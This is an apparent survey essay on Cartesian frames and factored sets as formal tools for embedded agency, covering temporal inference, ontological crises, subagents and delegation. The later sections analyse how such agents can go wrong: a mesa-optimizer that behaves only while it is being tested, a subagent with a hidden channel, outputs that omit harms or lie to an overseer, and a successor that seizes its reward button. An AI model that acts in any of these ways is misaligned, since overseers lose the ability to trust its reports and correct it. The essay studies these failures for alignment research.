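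Causal abstraction has an advantage when the match between levels is only approximate, as it nearly always is for an agent with limited resources. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) allows any map that covers all the coarse variables and their values, and defines an error that is zero when the two levels are consistent. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) measures how far a coarse model is from being a valid abstraction, one intervention at a time. Frames and factored sets have no counterpart to these measures. But the field hasn't agreed on what an abstraction is. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Lorenz and Tull unify several of the competing definitions and note that there is no consensus on which one suits which situation.

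### When a better model leaves out what the agent values

An ontological crisis is a hard test for any account of levels, because the agent discovers the new description only after it has formed its goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a goal across. Let *U* be a utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ be a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The new utility of a state is the old utility of the state it maps to. The map can be uncertain, in which case φ(*x* | *y*) is the probability that the new state *y* corresponds to the old state *x*, and we can take an average:

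$$U_{\text{new}}(y) = \sum_x \varphi(x \mid y)\, U(x)$$

The easy case is a new model that only adds detail. The map *p* from detailed worlds to coarse ones then serves as φ, and each detailed world gets the utility of its coarse version. Frames suit this case well, since *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats a table of utilities as a frame over coarser worlds.

Often neither description refines the other. We can still compare them with a factored set if *S* contains both and we add probabilities. Suppose an agent gets 10 if two bits match, and its new model describes only the first bit. If the second bit is 0 with probability 0.7, then "the first bit is 0" is worth 7 and "the first bit is 1" is worth 3. If the second bit is fair, both are worth 5 and the agent no longer has a preference. The two bits are orthogonal, so if the agent had cared only about the second, the factored set would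 show that it loses its preference whatever the probabilities.

But an agent in a crisis doesn't have such a set. *S* would have to include the new description from the start, and the crisis happens because the agent didn't foresee that description. De Blanc's proposal at least includes a way to look for the map. The map should depend on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels, and should make the models' predictions about sensory data as similar as possible. Neither of Garrabrant's formalisms has such a procedure.

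More recent work studies when a translation exists. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one agent's variables must be functions of the other's, and the theorems still hold if the conditions are only approximately true. Sam Eisenstat, a co-author of *Factored Space Models*, has since developed condensation, a theory of how to organise a description of the world into concepts. It includes a theorem on when different agents will arrive at the same concepts. *Research Directions in Condensation* surveys how the theory might develop. These results would help an agent whose old concepts still correspond to something in the new model.

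Sometimes a goal refers to something that doesn't exist in the new model. Suppose someone wants to keep the ghost in the attic happy, and then learns that the noises come from mice. The obvious map from the new model to the old one sends every world to "there is no ghost", so every world gets the same utility and the person has no reason to prefer any of them. In a factored set restricted to the worlds that are still possible, "is the ghost happy?" has only one answer and an empty history. To save any part of the goal, someone would have to work out what the person valued about a happy ghost, which might have been a quiet house. This is a value learning problem, which neither formalism addresses.

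## Could an agent learn such a model from inside the world?

In every example so far, someone who already knew how the world works wrote down the model. An embedded agent would have to infer it from what it sees. Cartesian frames don't help with this. A frame is a complete table, and an agent that acts once brings about a single world in it. The agent doesn't find out which column it was in or what the other rows would have led to, and the theory has no procedure for filling in the rest. Factored sets do come with a method for inferring part of a model from data.

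### Finding an order in two bits

Suppose a machine prints two bits at a time. After a huge number of trials, we know that it prints 00 with probability 1%, 01 with 9%, 10 with 81% and 11 with 9%. We want to know whether one bit comes before the other.

Pearl's method looks for independences among the variables it starts with. If these are just the two bits, it finds none. When the second bit is 1, the first is 0 half the time, but when the second is 0, the first is 0 only 1 time in 82. The data fit equally well whether the first bit affects the second, the second affects the first, or something else affects both, so the method can't determine the order of the bits.

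The talk *Finite Factored Sets* adds another question: is the first bit independent of whether the bits match?

| | bits match | bits differ | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| first bit is 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| first bit is 1 | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Each entry is the product of its row and column totals, so the row and column variables are independent. Garrabrant proves from this that the first bit comes before the second.

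Let Ω be the set of outcomes we can tell apart, here the four strings. An *orthogonality database* is a pair *D* = (*O*, *N*), where *O* and *N* are sets of triples (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) of questions about Ω. A triple in *O* requires *X* and *Y* to be orthogonal given *Z*, and a triple in *N* requires them not to be.

A *factored set model* of Ω is, as before, a factored set (*S*, *B*) with a function *f* from *S* to Ω. *S* can be larger than Ω, so a model can include hidden details that we never observe. Any question *X* about Ω becomes a question *f*⁻¹(*X*) about *S*, whose answer for an element *s* is the answer to *X* for *f*(*s*). The model satisfies *D* if

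$$f^{-1}(X) \perp f^{-1}(Y) \mid f^{-1}(Z)$$

holds for every triple in *O* and fails for every triple in *N*. We can infer that *X* is before *Y* if *f*⁻¹(*X*) is strictly before *f*⁻¹(*Y*) in every model that satisfies *D*.

The rules come from the probabilities. We treat each independence we find as an orthogonality, which assumes that it isn't a coincidence. For the two bits, two rules are enough. One is that *First* is orthogonal to *Match*. The other is that *Match* isn't orthogonal to itself, which just means that both of its answers are possible. Take any model that satisfies these rules, and write *h* for histories in that model:

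- *Second* and *Match* together settle *First*, so *h*(*First*) ⊆ *h*(*Second*) ∪ *h*(*Match*). Since *h*(*First*) shares nothing with *h*(*Match*), it lies inside *h*(*Second*).
- *First* and *Second* together settle *Match*, so by the same reasoning *h*(*Match*) also lies inside *h*(*Second*).
- *h*(*Match*) isn't empty and contains nothing from *h*(*First*). So *h*(*Second*) contains a factor that *h*(*First*) lacks.

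The first bit is therefore strictly before the second in every such model. Adding rules can only exclude models, so it can't overturn the conclusion. (If the rules contradict each other, no model is left and every claim about order is trivially true.) In the simplest model, the machine picks the first bit, separately picks whether the bits will match, and prints the second bit that these two choices determine.

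Pearl's rules nearly give this answer if someone adds *Match* as a third variable. They then identify the second bit as a collider, so it can't affect the first. Factored sets instead count every question about Ω as a variable from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a precedent for this, an earlier method that infers causes from independences between functions of variables, though only for two binary variables. Garrabrant also grants that Pearl's method can find some orders that his can't, because Pearl's assumes more about the variables.

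In Garrabrant's second example, which has three bits, the third bit usually copies the second and otherwise depends only on chance. If we apply Pearl's method to just the three bits, we find that the first and third are independent once we know the second. This fits a chain in either direction, or a fork with the second bit in the middle. If we also use *Match*, six rules are enough to prove that the first bit is before the second and the second is before the third.

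Garrabrant's model for these rules has 12 elements. Its factors are *First*, *Match* and a three-way choice between printing 0, printing 1 and copying the second bit. Another model has only eight elements, and its third factor is whether the second and third bits match. The two models differ in how the third bit is determined, but the order is the same in both.

### Grue and bleen

The same reasoning can compare concepts. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and its number and colour vary independently. The symbol is *grue* if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and *bleen* if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Grue and bleen look artificial, but the definitions alone don't show which concepts are more basic, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define a blue symbol as a bleen 0 or a grue 1.

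Data can show it. We can reuse the probabilities from the two bits.

| String | Symbol | In the other vocabulary | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | blue 0 | bleen 0 | 1% |
| 01 | green 0 | grue 0 | 9% |
| 10 | green 1 | bleen 1 | 81% |
| 11 | blue 1 | grue 1 | 9% |

The first bit is the number, the second is whether the symbol is grue or bleen, and the colour is whether the two bits match. By the same proof, number and colour both come strictly before grueness. Someone who recorded only number and grueness would see that they are correlated, and could discover colour as the combination of the two that is independent of number. Garrabrant calls this *conceptual inference*. It could help a reasoner that starts with the wrong variables, such as a doctor who has misidentified a symptom.

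The method favours whichever questions vary independently, and which ones do depends on how the symbols were made. If a machine chose number and grueness separately, the method would favour grue over blue, which seems right for that machine. If all four symbols were equally likely, it would favour neither.

Goodman's own puzzle was why the emeralds we have seen are evidence that later ones will be green, when the same emeralds fit "grue" equally well. Garrabrant's method doesn't solve this puzzle, because it starts from known probabilities. Anyone who estimates those probabilities from a sample has already assumed that later symbols will resemble earlier ones.

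Filan pointed out that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the ones a system uses. Garrabrant answered that the neurons of a trained neural network might be like grue, with the more natural concepts spread across combinations of neurons. He didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly.

### Coincidences

Suppose another machine picks the second bit first, and makes it 1 with probability 18%. If the second bit is 1, it makes the first bit 1 half the time. If the second bit is 0, it makes the first bit 1 with probability 81/82. This machine prints the four strings with the same probabilities as before, so we would again infer that the first bit comes before the second, but this time we would be wrong about how the machine works.

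The usual defence is that such a machine needs very precise settings. The first bit is independent of *Match* exactly when

$$P(00)\,P(10) = P(01)\,P(11)$$

A machine that picks *First* and *Match* separately satisfies this equation whatever its settings are. The other machine has three settings, and most combinations of them violate it. For example, if we raise the 18% to 20%, the bits match 8.9% of the time when the first bit is 0 and 11.2% of the time when it is 1. If we chose its settings at random from a continuous range, it would satisfy the equation with probability zero.

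This defence works for exact probabilities, but an agent has only estimates. With the 20% setting, the gap between 8.9% and 11.2% reaches twice its standard error only after about 6,200 trials. An agent that had seen only a few hundred trials would probably find no dependence and infer the wrong order. The more questions it tests, the more often it will make this mistake.

Some coincidences are deliberate. To encrypt a bit with a one-time pad, we toss a fair coin and flip the bit if the coin lands heads. The message is independent of the coin and of the encrypted bit, since otherwise the encryption would leak information. But the coin and the encrypted bit together determine the message. As with the two fair bits, the independences can't both be orthogonalities, because the message would then have an empty history.

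Garrabrant and colleagues use such examples to show how independence differs from orthogonality. In temporal inference, such an example means that no model satisfies all the rules. Garrabrant suggested to Filan that we could interpret every independence as an orthogonality and check for a contradiction. This detects the problem with the encrypted message but not with the machine that picks the second bit first, because that machine's data fit a consistent model with the wrong order.

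The later work on factored spaces helps a little here. A structural independence survives every small change to the probabilities of the factors, so someone who watched a machine while its settings drifted would have better evidence about its structure than someone who saw it at one setting. In the 18% machine, the independence would disappear as soon as the 18% changed.

### Deciding what follows from a database

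In 2021, Garrabrant didn't know whether temporal inference is decidable, that is, whether some procedure can always determine if an order follows from a given database. Searching through the models can show that an order doesn't follow, because one model in which it fails is enough. But there are infinitely many models, so this search can't confirm that an order follows unless someone proves that only models up to a certain size need checking. Searching for proofs like the one for two bits can confirm an order, but the search might run forever if there is no proof.

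Even if the problem is decidable, solving it may be slow. If *S* has 16 elements, there are five ways to factor it, ignoring labels, and for each there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, functions from *S* to our four strings. Garrabrant knew of no efficient method. He told Filan he would like someone to write a program that searches for proofs, which might at least turn up good examples.

The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues strengthens the theory such a program would rely on, but its main results don't include a procedure for inferring a model.

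Garrabrant also proposes skipping the database and inferring time directly from the probabilities. Five binary factors have only five adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over ten outcomes has nine. The distributions that the factors can produce therefore form a surface of at most five dimensions within the nine-dimensional space of all distributions. The shape of that surface might reveal something about the factors even when no two questions are independent.

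### Infinitely many factors

Histories can fail to exist when there are infinitely many factors. Take all infinite strings of bits, with one factor for each position, and ask whether a string has finitely many ones. Changing finitely many bits never changes the answer, so for every *n*, the bits after position *n* are enough to determine it. No bit belongs to all of these sets, so a smallest set that determines the answer would have to be empty. But the empty set doesn't determine the answer, so there is no smallest set that does.

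We could define the history as the intersection of all the sufficient sets. The question of whether there are finitely many ones would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself, like a question with only one possible answer. This fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law, which implies that if the bits are independent, the probability of finitely many ones is either 0 or 1. Garrabrant still dislikes this definition because other properties of histories fail under it.

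The fundamental theorem also has a problem when there are infinitely many bits. If the bits are independent, at least one of the all-0 and all-1 strings must have probability zero, so the questions "are all the bits 0?" and "are all the bits 1?" are independent in every allowed distribution. But each question depends on every bit, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal.

Garrabrant conjectured in 2021 that the theorem still holds when there are finitely many factors, even if a factor has infinitely many possible values. He hoped that a theory with infinitely many factors could describe continuous time. The 2024 version by Garrabrant and colleagues covers only finite sets. Mayer extends the theory beyond finite sets by starting from a family of independent random quantities and defining histories for anything that depends only on that family. He also shows that only one definition of history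 meets a few natural requirements.

### The observer is outside the world

All of this assumes an observer who knows the probability of every outcome. Filan asked how someone could apply the method to their own life, which they can't repeat. Garrabrant answered that it makes most sense for a trial that can be repeated "an obnoxious number of times". He added that the uses of factored sets he has in mind for embedded agents differ from temporal inference.

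The size of the model is one obstacle. Ten binary variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds. A probability distribution over them has 1,023 free numbers, which an agent might manage. But every partition of the worlds counts as a variable, and the number of partitions has nearly 2,000 digits. A causal graph on the same ten variables needs at most 40 probabilities if no node has more than two parents. Garrabrant acknowledges that Pearl's ready-made variables keep the problem small, and that his own approach loses this advantage. An embedded agent needs a small model, so it can't consider every partition.

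The problem gets worse if the model has to include the agent. An agent with *n* bits of memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible memory states, so any world-model that distinguishes them all needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> worlds. The agent can't store a separate probability for each world in only *n* bits.

The true world may also be missing from the agent's hypotheses. The method considers every factored set model of Ω, but someone has to choose Ω first. If the machine later prints a red symbol, no element of Ω matches it, and the method has no way to add one. This is the failure of realizability that Demski and Garrabrant list under embedded world-models.

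The agent's own actions also affect the data. Suppose an agent reads the first bit and then writes the second, and its policy is to always copy. The two bits then carry the same information, so in every model they have the same history and neither is strictly before the other. The agent's policy has removed the evidence that it read the first bit before it wrote the second. If the agent changes its policy as it learns, its trials also don't come from a single distribution.

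Garrabrant proposes, but does not develop, an extension that lets *f* leave out some elements of *S*, so that some outcomes are hidden. This would suit an agent that keeps records only of the trials it survives, such as the umbrella-carrier that a meteor might strike. Temporal inference has a definition and some results, but the problem of learning from inside the world has not been addressed.

### Predicting a world that includes oneself

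Two papers from 2025 apply Bayesian learning to that problem. Both study agents that predict a single stream of events that includes their own actions. Neither paper infers factors or an order in time.

Wyeth and Hutter start from AIXI, which considers programs that take its actions as inputs. Their variant, *joint AIXI*, instead considers hypotheses that generate the actions as well as the percepts, meaning the observations and rewards that the agent receives. Let ξ be a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses in a very broad class. After a history *h* and an action *a*, the probability of the next percept *e* is

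$$\xi(e \mid h\,a) = \frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

Hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions well gain weight, so the agent's own choices count as evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory.

The true history isn't among these hypotheses, because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything the hypotheses can describe. Wyeth and Hutter therefore make no assumptions about the actions and treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

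The negative result concerns a simple environment in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its action, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of matching rewards falls to zero. With AIXI's usual mixture, that probability stays above a fixed positive level because the copying environment is one of the hypotheses.

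The positive result comes from a small correction. Some hypotheses allow the sequence to end at any point, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter rescale them to add up to 1:

$$\hat{\xi}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'} \xi(x' \mid x_{<t})}$$

With this change, if a deterministic environment in the class never stops, the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever the agent does. So in the copying environment, the missing probability must have gone to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit.

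The proof doesn't cover environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it will extend to them. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences of actions that cause the failure, or whether it would learn to act well. An agent can make good predictions about the actions it takes and still make bad ones about the actions it rejects.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assumes more and proves more. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a law that covers the agent and its environment together. The paper assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true universe μ has positive weight in the agent's mixture ξ. Let *D*(ξ, μ | *h*) be the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any future event after history *h*. By a classical theorem, if *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the history up to time *t*, then with probability 1

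$$D(\xi, \mu \mid h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

This guarantee applies to a single history, so the agent doesn't need to rerun the world. The world can also keep changing, for example because other agents are learning. In the standard theory, the total prediction error is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. So if simpler universes have more weight, the agent learns them faster.

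The difficulty is finding a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, which is the grain of truth problem again. If one agent's hypotheses leave out the other agent's best policy, adding that policy changes the first agent's beliefs. This may change the first agent's own best policy to one that the other agent's hypotheses leave out.

The paper solves this with the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. It proves that such a predictor exists and that agents with a grain of truth come to play strategies close to the best response to their own beliefs, including beliefs about what their choices reveal about other agents. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take.

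Both papers leave the problem of size unsolved, because their agents have unlimited computation. The grain of truth comes from making the predictor powerful enough to handle universes that contain it, whereas Emmy has to use a model that leaves out most of her world. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles are an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they call the lack of computational limits its main drawback, and a serious one.

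Wyeth and Hutter also describe an older model at the opposite extreme, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

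## Do they help keep subagents and successors aligned?

An embedded agent can have parts that pursue goals of their own (the problem of subsystem alignment), and it may have to leave its goals to a successor that it doesn't fully understand (the problem of robust delegation). To ask whether a part shares the goals of the whole, we first need to know what makes one agent a part of another. The theory of Cartesian frames defines this exactly, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild consider this definition the theory's most intriguing feature.

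### Commitments and teams

The driver from the earlier example can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she faces the same weather with fewer options, and her new frame is an *additive subagent* of the old one. In general, *C* is an additive subagent of *D* if

$$C \simeq (X, Z, f) \quad \text{and} \quad D \simeq (Y, Z, f) \quad \text{with } X \subseteq Y$$

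Here *f* gives the world that each pair of options produces, and ≃ again means that two frames are the same apart from labels and duplicate rows and columns. *Committing* keeps the rows in *X* and deletes the rest.

*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* points out that precommitment is formally just the deletion of rows, which can represent many situations other than the deliberate decision at some moment that the word suggests. The driver's new frame would be the same if a landslide had closed the country road. The theory also doesn't explain what would stop her from breaking her commitment.

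A *multiplicative subagent* is like a member of a team. Let *X* be the member's options, *Y* the options of the teammates, and *Z* the options of everything outside the team. Then

$$C \simeq (X,\; Y \times Z,\; f) \quad \text{and} \quad D \simeq (X \times Y,\; Z,\; f)$$

The team chooses from *X* and *Y* together, while the member chooses only from *X* and treats the teammates as part of the environment. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes the team as an AI supervisor that controls two robots at once. Teams can contain smaller teams. In an example from Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, a personal assistant may be a subagent of both the sales department and the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

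*Externalizing* produces multiplicative subagents by moving one of an agent's choices into its environment. It works on a single mind as well as on a group. Rohin Shah gives the example of Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. Suppose she knows two recipes and two restaurants, so she has four options. If we externalize the choice between cooking and eating out, the remaining agent is the part of Alice that carries out whichever plan it receives.

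| | plan is to cook | plan is to eat out |
|---|---|---|
| pasta or Thai | pasta | Thai |
| pasta or pizza | pasta | pizza |
| curry or Thai | curry | Thai |
| curry or pizza | curry | pizza |

Alice controls whether she cooks. The part of her in the table doesn't control this but observes it, because it has an option for every way of responding to the two plans. If Alice had committed to eating out instead, she would have had two rows, "Thai" and "pizza", and no cooking to respond to.

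A general subagent can combine both relations. Garrabrant proves that *C* is a subagent of *D* exactly when *C* is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of *D*. For example, a group of children might choose between playing baseball and football. Choosing football is a commitment, and Alice the football player is a member of the resulting team. She has different options from Alice the baseball player, so she needs a different frame.

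A subagent can't ensure anything that the larger agent can't. If a team member has an option that guarantees a property whatever the teammates do, the team can guarantee it too by combining that option with any choice for the teammates. This is limited reassurance, since the team may have this power only because one member does, and that member can use it without the others' agreement.

### Two people and a button

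Shah illustrates teams with a big red button that either Alice or Bob can press. The possible worlds differ only in whether someone presses it. The team of Alice and Bob has complete control, and its environment has only one option.

| Team | the only environment |
|---|---|
| press | pressed |
| don't press | not pressed |

Alice's frame treats Bob as part of the environment.

| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
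|---|---|---|
| press | pressed | pressed |
| don't press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button gets pressed, but she can't prevent it, so she doesn't control it. Bob's frame is identical.

Knowing both members' frames isn't enough to work out the team's. Suppose a third person, Charlie, can also press the button. For Alice, Bob and Charlie together have four combinations of choices, but three of them give the same column, in which somebody else presses. After we delete the duplicates, her frame is the same as the one above, and so is Bob's. But the team of Alice and Bob now has a different frame.

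| Team, with Charlie outside it | Charlie presses | Charlie doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| press | pressed | pressed |
| don't press | pressed | not pressed |

This team can no longer keep the button unpressed. The tensor operation, which combines two frames into a team, gives this weaker team even when Charlie doesn't exist. Garrabrant therefore defines *sub-tensors*, which remove some of the extra columns but keep enough to preserve each member's own frame. Alice and Bob have exactly two sub-tensors, one for each team above, and the members' frames don't determine which is correct.

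The problem goes away if each world records which people pressed the button. Alice's table then shows whether she pressed it, and Bob's shows whether he did. Each cell of the team's table can be filled in only one way, and Charlie's influence can't go unnoticed in a column that looks like Bob's. So whether we can understand a whole agent from separate descriptions of its parts depends on how detailed those descriptions are. A description that records only the final result can leave out another party that affects it.

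### A team in three factors

A factored set can represent this team with three factors, one for each person's choice. Alice is one factor, and the team of Alice and Bob is a pair of factors. Garrabrant notes that the same construction works whenever one frame is a multiplicative subagent of another. But the environment, which is Charlie here, must have more than one option. Otherwise it can't be a factor, and only Alice and Bob are left.

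Garrabrant told Filan about a more general definition. Let *A* be the choice of a possible subagent, *T* the output of the larger agent, and *M* the high-level world model that records what matters. Then *A* is a subagent of *T* if

$$A \perp M \mid T$$

Once we know the team's output, we learn nothing more about anything that matters from what the member chose. Garrabrant's example is a team whose internal discussions never leave its own platform, so the members affect the world only through the team's official output.

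To test this on the button example, let *T* be "does anyone on the team press?" and let *M* be "does the button get pressed?". If somebody on the team presses, the answer to *M* is yes. If nobody does, Alice didn't press, and the answer depends only on Charlie. Alice is therefore a subagent of the team. But if *M* also includes who pressed the button, Alice is not a subagent, because knowing that somebody on the team pressed doesn't determine whether it was Alice.

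For subsystem alignment, this definition could help detect a part with a private channel to the outside world. If Alice secretly phones a journalist, her choices affect the world without going through the team's output, and the condition fails. However, the definition only covers containment and doesn't restrict a part's goals, so a part can satisfy the condition and still work against the whole through the official channel.

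It also counts too many things as subagents. A coin toss in another building that affects neither the team nor anything in *M* satisfies the condition, so the coin counts as a subagent of every team. The condition is also symmetric, so it still holds if we swap the member and the world. Filan found this strange and asked whether restricting what counts as an agent could break the symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could, but saw no good reason to add such a restriction. The corresponding relation between frames isn't symmetric, and he acknowledged that translating it to factored sets may lose something.

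### Parts that work against the whole

A frame records which choices a part has, but not what the part wants. Suppose Alice prefers pasta to curry and Thai food to pizza. A part of her that shares these preferences picks the top row of the dinner table, and a part with the opposite preferences picks the bottom row. Both parts have the same frame, so no test based only on the frame can tell them apart.

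A related idea in philosophy, the *independence thesis*, holds that rational agents can form irrational groups and irrational agents can form rational ones. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild suggest that frames could help to study it, because they let us treat a group as an agent and hold it to the same standard as its members. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how this might work. As a single agent that wants the highest total payoff, the pair has four options, and the best is for both to cooperate, for a total of 6. But each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and if both defect the total is 2. The pair's frame includes the option worth 6 but doesn't show that the players won't take it.

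The same paper raises three questions without answering them: whether the values of the parts match those of the whole, how sensitive the whole's success is to misaligned parts, and which parts are most important to keep aligned. If we add a list of bad outcomes, we can use a frame to partly answer the last two. Suppose pressing the button would be a disaster. If either person can press it, Alice can cause the disaster alone. If the button works only when both press it, she can prevent the disaster alone but can't cause it alone. If the button works when any two of three people press it, no one can cause or prevent the disaster alone.

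This kind of analysis measures how much damage a misaligned part could do. It suits a committee whose members we already know, and Garrabrant says he wouldn't be surprised if frames helped with committees and with the concepts behind subsystem alignment. But Demski and Garrabrant want to know how to get a part to do its job instead of convincing the rest of the system that it has. They also want to avoid giving every part a copy of the whole system's goal, since the parts are supposed to make the problem smaller. Neither formalism represents the goals or beliefs that such a design would have to connect.

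The hardest case is a mesa-optimizer that nobody meant to create. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a search for a good way to make pizza finds a program whose goal is to knead dough. The program makes pizza for as long as the search is checking it. We can put this program and one that always makes pizza in the same Cartesian frame.

| | during testing | after testing |
|---|---|---|
| always make pizza | pizza | pizza |
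| make pizza only while tested | pizza | dough and no pizza |

To model the search's limited information, we delete the column it doesn't check. This operation, called *assuming* in the theory of frames, restricts the environment's options as committing restricts the agent's. The two rows are then identical, so they collapse into one. The frame correctly represents the search as unable to distinguish the programs, but the theory doesn't cover which one the search is more likely to find.

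Demski and Garrabrant doubt that adding columns, for example by repeatedly simulating the end of testing, would be enough. Machine learning normally aims for good average performance, but a program that deliberately misbehaves can place a single error where it does the most damage. A frame with every relevant column would reveal the misbehavior, but whoever wrote the frame would already have to know how the program behaves in each column. Frames and factored sets offer definitions and results about what a part is, but they don't address when a search produces an unintended optimizer.

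### A later self as a subagent

Frames fit well with Demski and Garrabrant's view that an agent's future self is a kind of successor, because Garrabrant represents the later self as a subagent of the earlier one.

Shah explains the construction with a game of chess in which Alice plays white. Alice sees Bob's first move before she chooses her second. But Bob's first move isn't observable in her frame for the whole game, because she can't make her own first move depend on it. If we externalize her first move, we get a frame in which Alice has only her later moves left to choose, and Bob's first move is observable in that frame.

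To check this, we can shrink the game to three moves (Alice, Bob, Alice) with two choices each.

| | whole game | after Alice's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's options | 8 | 16 |
| Environment's options | 4 | 4 |
| Does she control her first move? | yes | no |
| Does she observe Bob's reply? | no | yes |

At the start, Alice has eight options, because she has two first moves and, for each, four ways to respond to Bob's two possible replies. Bob has four policies, because his reply can depend on her move. After her first move, the environment's four options are the combinations of that move and Bob's reply. Alice's later self has a plan for each combination, which makes 2⁴ = 16 options. She has more options than before but less control, because she can now only respond to her first move, not choose it.

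In a longer game, we can externalize one more move at each step and get a sequence of frames. Garrabrant proves that the agent never gains control of a property along such a sequence and never loses the ability to observe one. He compares the passage of time to a ritual in which an agent gives up control of the world in exchange for the ability to make its choices depend on the world.

To build the sequence, Garrabrant represents each moment by a partition of the possible worlds. Two worlds are in the same part if they agree up to that moment, so later partitions are more detailed. The construction takes these partitions as given, so whoever uses it must already know the order of the moves. This may be one reason he concluded, in the 2021 work on factored sets, that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. In a factored set for the same small game, the order follows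 from the factors. The history of Bob's reply contains Alice's first move, and the history of her second move contains the whole history of Bob's reply.

The chess example also leaves out the difficult part of delegation. The frame for the whole game lists every policy that Alice's later self could follow and the result of each, so the Alice who makes the first move can pick the best one and doesn't need to trust anyone. Real agents can't do this. Demski and Garrabrant point out that there are far more policies than actions, yet updateless decision theory requires the earlier, less capable self to search through them. For instance, an agent with two possible actions that receives ten bits of information has 2<sup>1,024</sup> policies to compare.

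A successor may also be able to ensure things that the original agent couldn't. It then can't be a subagent of the original, because a subagent can ensure only what the original can. A morphism from the original's frame to the successor's can still relate the two, but it shows only that the successor is at least as powerful, not whether it uses that power for or against the original.

### A standard for trustworthy outputs

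Garrabrant's most direct proposal about oversight comes from his work on counterfactable events. An event is counterfactable if it makes everything in its own history irrelevant to what the agent cares about. In 2022 he applied this idea to an opaque machine learning system whose overseer sees only its output. The output's history is all the information and computation that went into it. An output normally leaves out most of this history, which is a problem if it omits something the overseer cares about. Garrabrant proposes that a trustworthy output should screen off its history from everything the overseer cares about, so that nothing further about how the system produced it would matter to the overseer.

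Demski and Garrabrant's example of a subagent that only wants to make money suggests a simple model, in which a system evaluates plans and reports whether each one saves money. A plan can save money by being efficient, by dumping waste in a river, or by doing both, and the overseer cares about the river.

| Is the plan efficient? | Does it dump waste? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | saves money |
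| yes | yes | saves money |
| no | yes | saves money |
| no | no | doesn't save money |

The output "saves money" fails Garrabrant's standard because both facts are in its history, and among the three plans that receive it, some dump waste and one doesn't. If the system adds a note on whether the plan dumps waste, the output passes. The note doesn't have to mention efficiency, because the overseer doesn't care how a clean plan saves money. The system already used the information about waste to produce the original output, so it doesn't need to learn anything new to write the note. Garrabrant finds it encouraging that a more specific output that passes always exists and never requires information from outside the original output's history.

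The standard also excludes lies. Suppose we add a third factor for whether the system writes its notes honestly. The output "saves money, doesn't dump waste" now covers some plans that do dump waste. This output fails the standard because the system's honesty is part of the history and affects the river. But the standard gives the overseer no way to find out that a system is dishonest.

A commenter raised the related objection that the system could meet the standard by printing its complete program trace, the record of every intermediate step of its computation. The trace contains all the relevant information, but an overseer wouldn't know which function of it reveals whether the system is lying, and finding that function seems to be the main part of the problem. Garrabrant agreed and said he had been sloppy in treating the output and the overseer's understanding of it as the same thing.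 He said the understanding, not the output, should screen off the history.

This correction makes the standard much better but much harder to apply. A factored set doesn't include an overseer who might misread a trace, so "our understanding of the output" has to come from outside the theory. Garrabrant also says that the history of a real system's output is only analogous to a history in a factored set. The proposal is useful for judging methods of oversight because it explains what is wrong with an output that is true but leaves out the river, but it doesn't provide a way to get the missing information.

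### Trust, values and correction

The remaining problems of robust delegation depend on things that both formalisms leave out. Demski and Garrabrant explain why ordinary Bayesian decision theory can't easily express Vingean reflection, which is trust in a successor the agent can't predict. An ideal Bayesian agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If it knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows which optimal policy that self will follow, so it never has to trust a decision it can't work out. Frames and factored sets have the same limitation because they can't represent logical uncertainty.

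Existing work on Vingean reflection uses agents that reason with proofs, and has to get around the Löbian obstacle. According to Demski and Garrabrant, its positive results cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that look for any outcome above an acceptable threshold. Neither frames nor factored sets represent proofs, so they do not address this problem.

A simple approach to value learning is to have a person press a reward button whenever the successor does something good. But the successor may take control of the button, which researchers call *wireheading*. A Cartesian frame clearly shows the successor's incentive to do this.

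| | person is attentive | person is distracted |
|---|---|---|
| do the task | task done, reward | task done, no reward |
| seize the button | task not done, reward | task not done, reward |

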